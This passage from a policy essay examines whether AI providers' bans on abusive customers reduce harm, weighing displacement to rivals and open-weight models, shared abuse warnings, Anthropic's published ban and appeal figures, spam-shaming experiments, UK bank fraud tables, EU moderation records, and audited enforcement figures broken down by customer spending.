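A customer banned by one AI provider can open an account with another. Moving is often easier than it was for McColo's customers, who had to rebuild the systems that controlled their botnets. A fraudster who writes phishing emails may only have to paste the same instructions into a different chatbot. Some abusers, like the dating-app studio, already use several models.

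Abusers removed by a provider can return to it through resellers, much as they could return to web hosts through MaxiDed's merchants. Banning a reseller stops more abuse than banning one of its users, but only until another reseller takes over its business.

People can use an open-weight model without a provider. Its maker publishes the weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The maker can't withdraw the copy or see how people use it, and a skilled user can often train away its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. At the end of 2026, the leading open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models.

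Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so many users rent computers or buy access from a company that runs the model for them. Those companies can also refuse customers. Extremist websites that run their own servers still depend on other companies in a similar way. ADL's *Bad Gateway* explains that a site can go offline if it lacks protection from denial-of-service attacks. But someone who runs a small model on a laptop doesn't depend on such companies.

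### When displacement still reduces harm

Even a short delay can justify a ban. If the fraudster who takes $50,000 a month needs three days to set up with another provider, the ban saves victims about $5,000, more than twice the provider's margin. But a fraudster who already has accounts at four providers can switch immediately, so the ban may save victims nothing.

Having to switch to a weaker model hinders abusers most when their work requires the best models. Suppose a closed model can find a serious flaw in hospital software and no open-weight model will be able to do so for another four months. Banning an attacker from the closed model gives the software's maker four months to find and fix the flaw, perhaps with the same model. If the maker does nothing, the ban only delays the attack until an open-weight model can find the flaw.

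An older open-weight model is probably good enough for ordinary scam messages, and banning the consultant in Mali didn't stop the surveillance there. A provider may still have good reason to stop helping with scams or surveillance, but it can't claim to have prevented all the harm.

A ban can make abuse harder to investigate. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's disconnection had sidelined police inquiries into its customers, and Jhaveri and colleagues describe botnet takedowns that disrupted researchers' efforts to collect evidence. An AI provider that bans a fraudster can no longer see what the fraudster does next. It could preserve the evidence and warn the likely victims before closing the account, as long as the delay does not expose those victims to more harm.

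### Common rules and shared warnings

A rule that applies to every large provider makes each ban more effective. In the example at the start of this section, 80 per cent of banned fraudsters carried on elsewhere. If the other providers also refused them and only 30 per cent found an alternative, a ban would prevent $39,500 of harm instead of $22,000. The first provider would still give up the same $2,000 margin, but it would be less likely to lose honest customers to a rival with weaker checks, which is the danger Anthropic saw in its data storage rule.

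Common rules can't eliminate the 30 per cent as long as capable open-weight models are available. They also need to cover resellers and companies that rent out computers, and identity rules for cloud companies could help with that.

Providers can make it harder for removed abusers to move elsewhere by warning one another about them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in AI systems. A useful warning might contain a stolen payment card's fingerprint, a phishing site's address or a description of the abuser's method, so that another provider could search its own accounts for matches.

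Jhaveri and colleagues describe how a lack of such cooperation measurably weakened the work of two security companies that banks paid to remove phishing sites. Each company knew about sites that imitated the other's clients, but they refused to share their lists for competitive reasons. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite a study of 25 blocklists, which found that more than 99 per cent of the abused resources appeared on only one list.

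Pooling abuse reports works best when criminals reuse the same resources. *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Amira, Ben-Yoash and colleagues, 2016) describes industry exchanges built on the idea that several criminal businesses may use the same hijacked computer. An abuser who changes cards, addresses and devices after every ban would leave other providers with little to match against shared reports.

Competition law limits how far the cooperation can go. Rivals who agree to refuse a customer may be organising an illegal boycott, and a provider could use a shared list to shut out a start-up that competes with it. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They had technical information in mind, such as malware signatures, which is easier to defend sharing than a list of banned customers. Providers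 would be safer if they shared the evidence and each decided for itself whether to ban a customer.

A mistaken ban also does more damage when providers share it. Belo lost access to Anthropic's models for about 15 hours, but if every provider had copied the decision, it would have had no alternative. The start-up in the earlier example would lose $200,000 if it couldn't use any model, which put the right threshold at about 80 per cent. Evidence that justifies closing one account may therefore be far too weak to justify excluding a customer from the whole market.

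Card companies already face this problem. Mastercard keeps a list called MATCH of merchants whose banks dropped them for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks. Other banks must check the list before accepting a merchant but may still accept one who is on it. Entries normally last five years, and a merchant who disputes one usually has to persuade the bank that made it, which has little to gain from reopening the case. AI providers could keep a similar list and let customers see their entries and appeal to someone other than the provider that banned them. They could also delete unproven suspicions after a few weeks, because fraudsters will probably have changed cards and addresses by then and the old entries would mostly affect honest companies that haven't.

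## Whether publishing enforcement figures changes conduct

Publishing enforcement figures costs a provider less than checking every customer's identity or paying for harm, because the provider already holds the data. Supporters of publication expect a company with embarrassing figures to improve its conduct before it loses customers or attracts a regulator's attention. Whether it does depends on which figures it publishes and whether anyone whose reaction matters to it reads them.

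### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic appears to be the only large AI provider that regularly publishes how many accounts it has banned. The totals appear in the February 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.1% |
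| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.1% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.4% |

Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for January to June 2025. Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals 25-fold between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic does not explain either increase. In February it linked 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories, but these would make up 0.2 per cent of the latest ban total.

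Neither reversal rate measures how accurate the bans were. The 11 per cent covers only people who appealed, and they may have had better cases than those who did not. Using the 0.4 per cent as an error rate assumes that every ban without an appeal was correct, but someone who wrongly loses a free account may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. A reviewer who repeats the detector's mistake also makes the bans look more accurate than they were. Neither rate includes the abusers whom Anthropic never found.

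Bulk closures can make the second rate look even better. Suppose 10.4 million of the 11.4 million bans were of fake accounts whose owners never appealed. All 42,000 reversals would then come from the other million bans, a reversal rate of 4.2 per cent.

People appealed against 3.6 per cent of bans in late 2025 and 3.5 per cent in early 2026. If nearly all the extra bans had been on throwaway accounts that nobody wanted back, that share should have fallen sharply. So either many of the extra bans affected people who cared about their accounts, or the operators of fake accounts appealed in bulk. Appeals also succeeded three times as often, so the number of wrongful bans probably rose, although more careful reviews could explain part of the change.

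### What other providers publish

OpenAI publishes no total for bans or appeals. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the numbers of government requests for user data and reports about child sexual abuse material, and links to its reports under EU law. OpenAI describes its other enforcement mainly through selected cases, such as the romance scammers and influence operations in Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

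OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it considers factors such as the severity of a violation and whether the user has broken the rules before. It does not mention what the customer pays, but this is weak evidence that spending has no influence, because the factors listed are only examples.

The child-safety figures are the easiest to compare, but they are a poor measure of how strictly each company enforces its rules. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation material, and Anthropic sent 15,079. But OpenAI has far more users, and it notes that it may send several reports about the same person or image. Google publishes its own count but does not specify how many of its reports involve AI, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

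Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish regular ban totals for customers of their AI models. They are evidently able to count suspensions, since all four companies or their sister businesses have released figures for other services. Google said it suspended 39.2 million advertising accounts in 2024. Microsoft reports on abusive material in consumer services such as OneDrive, and Meta counts the fake accounts it removes from Facebook. X, the social network in the same group as xAI, said it suspended 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024.

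### Why a total is a poor target

Anthropic's total of banned accounts counts a free account closed within a minute the same as a million-dollar customer removed after six months. It does not separate paying customers from free users, or phishing from a sign-up in the wrong country. One person who returns under 500 names is counted 500 times. The total also leaves out any large customer who was allowed to stay after four warnings, which is the case that matters most for the conflict of interest.

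A company that wanted an impressive total would therefore concentrate on cheap fake accounts. Suppose a spam network opens 10,000 free accounts every night and the provider's software closes them every morning. That produces 3.65 million bans a year. An investigator who spent the same year removing 20 fraudulent businesses would barely change the total, even if those businesses had taken $12 million from victims. If the provider required a telephone number at sign-up and the network gave up, the 3.65 million bans would disappear from the total.

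Enforcement totals can mislead readers. Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, almost as many as it had monthly users, and it caught most of them within minutes of their creation. The total number of decisions in the EU's moderation database can mislead in the same way. Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month, according to the data page *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, and these removals make up most of the total.

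### Experiments with spam rankings

The best tests of whether publicity changes conduct concern spam. *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) describes a website that named the ten worst sources of spam each month in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey. The researchers collected the same data for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran but kept it private. They estimated that publication reduced spam by about 16 per cent.

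That estimate is fragile. The researchers chose countries where they expected the website to get attention, and organisations there were already sending only about half as much spam as those in the comparison countries. Adjusting for earlier spam and network size shrank the estimated effect by more than four-fifths. Still, *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?* (Tang and Whinston, 2020) later found that organisations on the public list cut their spam more than others in the same country, as one would expect if embarrassment mattered.

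A second experiment separated the effect of publicity from that of information. He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, studied 7,919 American companies, grouped in threes by industry and size. In each group, one company received nothing, one received a private report on its spam, and one received a similar report with a warning that anyone could look up its figures. Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, writes that the private reports had no effect. Among companies with public figures, the quarter that sent the most spam cut it by a third, while those that sent less did not change how much they sent.

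Most of this spam came from hijacked computers. A medical centre near the top of the 2011 rankings found that one employee's account had sent thousands of messages, and it stopped the spam without losing any customers by asking her to change her password. These two experiments are poor guides to how an AI provider would react to published figures, because removing a fraudster who pays for the service means losing a customer.

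The third experiment comes closer. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues randomly chose half of 1,262 organisations in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. In July, September and November 2017, they emailed each of the chosen organisations its spam and phishing figures, its rank among its peers and a link to a public page. Spam fell by roughly 13 per cent on one of two measures and showed no clear change on the other. The effect had faded by the third email.

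Zhuang, Choi and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia* that phishing websites did not decline at internet providers and web hosts, but there was a statistically significant decline at other organisations. The researchers suggest that hosts had little reason to act because the people running the phishing sites were their customers.

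This pattern fits the revenue argument well, since publicity worked only where fixing the problem didn't reduce sales. But only 124 of the organisations hosted a phishing site during the study, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate improvement among them. The hosts may also have objected to inspecting what their customers published.

### Britain's bank-by-bank fraud tables

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) used publicity to try to change the conduct of companies that handle fraudsters' money. In *APP scams* (2023), it ordered the 14 largest banking groups to report how much of their customers' scam losses they refunded, how much their customers sent to fraudsters, and how much fraudsters received at other firms. The PSR had said in *Authorised push payment scams* (2022) that it wanted to improve their performance through "reputational incentives". The consultancy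 Lucerna had advised the PSR that customers would care which banks served scammers.

These tables are much more useful than a total of closed accounts. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) shows that Nationwide refunded 85 per cent of the money its customers lost to scams and Danske Bank 24 per cent. For every £1 million that entered accounts at Prepay Technologies, £3,132 came from scams, compared with £67 at NatWest. Rates like these expose small firms that a total would hide, such as Guavapay, which received fewer than 10,000 scam payments, but these made up nearly 11 per cent of all the payments it received.

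The PSR also collected the figures on smaller firms from the big banks, which knew where their customers' money had gone, rather than from the smaller firms themselves. The firms that had received the most scam payments could challenge the figures. AI has no comparable outside source, because victims' banks rarely know which model a fraudster used.

Even so, the tables seem to have had little direct effect. Frontier Economics found that most of the people it interviewed mentioned them only when prompted. Banks used them to compare themselves with competitors and to support requests for spending on fraud controls. Frontier found no clear evidence that badly ranked banks lost more customers. A few smaller firms did worry about supervisors or the press, and the consumer group Which? said its articles on the rankings drew an unusually large readership.

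By contrast, firms told Frontier that having to reimburse victims was an important reason for their new controls. This comparison may understate the effect of the tables. The PSR first published them in October 2023 and settled the reimbursement rule two months later, which left little time to observe the tables' effect on its own. Banks may also be more willing to admit that they responded to reimbursement costs than to a newspaper ranking.

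### Moderation records in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more detail than Britain's tables provide. When an online platform removes a post or suspends a user, it must state its reason and cite the law or rule it applied. Since September 2023, the European Commission has published these statements, without users' names, in a database that anyone can download.

Outsiders can use individual records to study how platforms enforce their rules. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million records to examine how far eight large platforms automated their decisions and in which countries the decisions applied. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) used 353 million decisions from the database's first 100 days to compare the eight largest social networks.

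Platforms write their own database entries, which makes the records less reliable. An early study of ten days of records found inconsistencies and breaches of the reporting rules, which *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) attributes to self-reporting. The German civil rights group GFF has complained to Ireland's regulator that TikTok systematically fails to give adequate reasons. The EU has since introduced a common template for platforms' summary reports, which should make companies easier to compare. All this research examines the quality of the records and the patterns in them, so it doesn't show whether publishing them made any platform stricter.

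The DSA covers only a small part of what AI providers do, because it applies to services that store or spread users' content, such as a page where people share their chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) therefore covers some features of the Claude.ai website between May and December 2025, and notes that the reporting template does not always suit such a service. OpenAI reports on government orders, users' notices and complaints under the same law. A company that uses an API to write phishing emails and sends them from its own servers would generally appear in neither report.

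### Which new laws reach customer enforcement

Most AI laws that require disclosure concern catastrophes. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for these reports, starting 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

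| Measure | Main duty | Does it reach ordinary abuse by customers? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and reports of critical incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and reports of critical incidents | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Only if the audit covers customer enforcement |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and reports of serious incidents for the most capable models | Rarely |
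| EU Digital Services Act | Figures on moderation and complaints | Only on services that store or spread users' content |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A fraudster who takes $50,000 a month falls far below that threshold. A provider could tolerate thousands of such customers without having an incident to report, although it might have to report a customer who used a model to attack a power grid.

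Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the standards covered decisions about abusive customers, the auditors could examine the conflict of interest directly. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors before anyone settles what the auditors must check.

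### Enforcement figures by customer spending

A provider could test whether revenue affects its enforcement by publishing what happened to suspected abusers at each level of spending. It would first have to grade the evidence against every account by the same standard. Then, for accounts with strong evidence of abuse, it would report how many it removed, how many it warned and kept, and how long each removal took after the first flag. The figures below are invented and cover accounts with strong evidence of fraud.

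| Customer's annual spending | Accounts | Removed | Typical time from first flag to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 | 49,000 (98%) | 1 day |
| Up to $10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 4 days |
| $10,000 to $1 million | 200 | 140 (70%) | 15 days |
| Over $1 million | 10 | 4 (40%) | 60 days |

This provider could truthfully say in a press release that it removed 98 per cent of the fraudsters it had identified, even though the breakdown shows that it kept six of the ten largest.

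Ten cases are enough to reveal a gap of that size. If large customers faced the same 90 per cent chance of removal as small ones, the provider would remove four or fewer out of ten about once in 7,000 years of reporting. A smaller gap would be harder to detect. The provider would remove eight or fewer by chance in about one year in four, so an auditor would need to combine figures from several years or providers.

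Large customers often have more innocent users, so the provider should also report how many people each group of accounts served, or let an auditor compare large and small customers with similar numbers of users. Separate figures for stolen cards and for fraud against outsiders would show whether the provider acts faster when it bears the losses.

An auditor is necessary because the provider could grade the evidence against its largest customers more leniently than the evidence against others. The auditor could take a random sample of 400 accounts, remove the names and spending figures, and ask independent reviewers to grade the evidence again. Some of the sample should come from accounts that the provider never flagged, since weak monitoring of large customers would otherwise go unnoticed. At three hours an account and $150 an hour, this would cost $180,000. The audit would still be incomplete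 for accounts with zero data retention, because the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs.

An auditor whom the provider selects and pays has the same financial dependence as Kraakman's gatekeepers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. Regulators read those reports and could punish the factories, so honest auditing alone may not have been enough to reduce pollution.

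### Abusers and trade secrets

Providers might object that the figures would help criminals. A figure showing that a provider removed 90 per cent of small fraudsters within four days would not reveal which words, cards or devices gave them away. Evidence that the provider was more lenient with large customers would be more useful to criminals, and a fraudster who makes $50,000 a month could afford to spend more to get the same leniency. Publishing the figures six months late would give the provider time to start treating large and small customers alike. If it did not, the public would have good reason to know about the difference.

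The risk to trade secrets also looks manageable. Competitors might want to know how many customers a provider has at each level of spending, but Anthropic has already given investors such figures for its largest customers. A provider that wanted to reveal less could publish percentages and give the counts only to the auditor.

Very small groups create a more serious problem. If only one customer spending above $10 million came under suspicion, its competitors might guess its name and treat an unproven allegation as fact. To reduce this risk, the provider could combine the highest spending bands in the public table, and the auditor could report privately to a regulator on the largest accounts.

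The provider might also try to improve its figures without improving its decisions. Meta's staff deleted the scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find, and an AI provider could ban a few large customers on thin evidence shortly before the reporting period ended. Publishing successful appeals by customer spending level would expose some of those bans. The auditor could find others by checking whether the evidence in the sampled cases met the provider's own standard when it closed each account.
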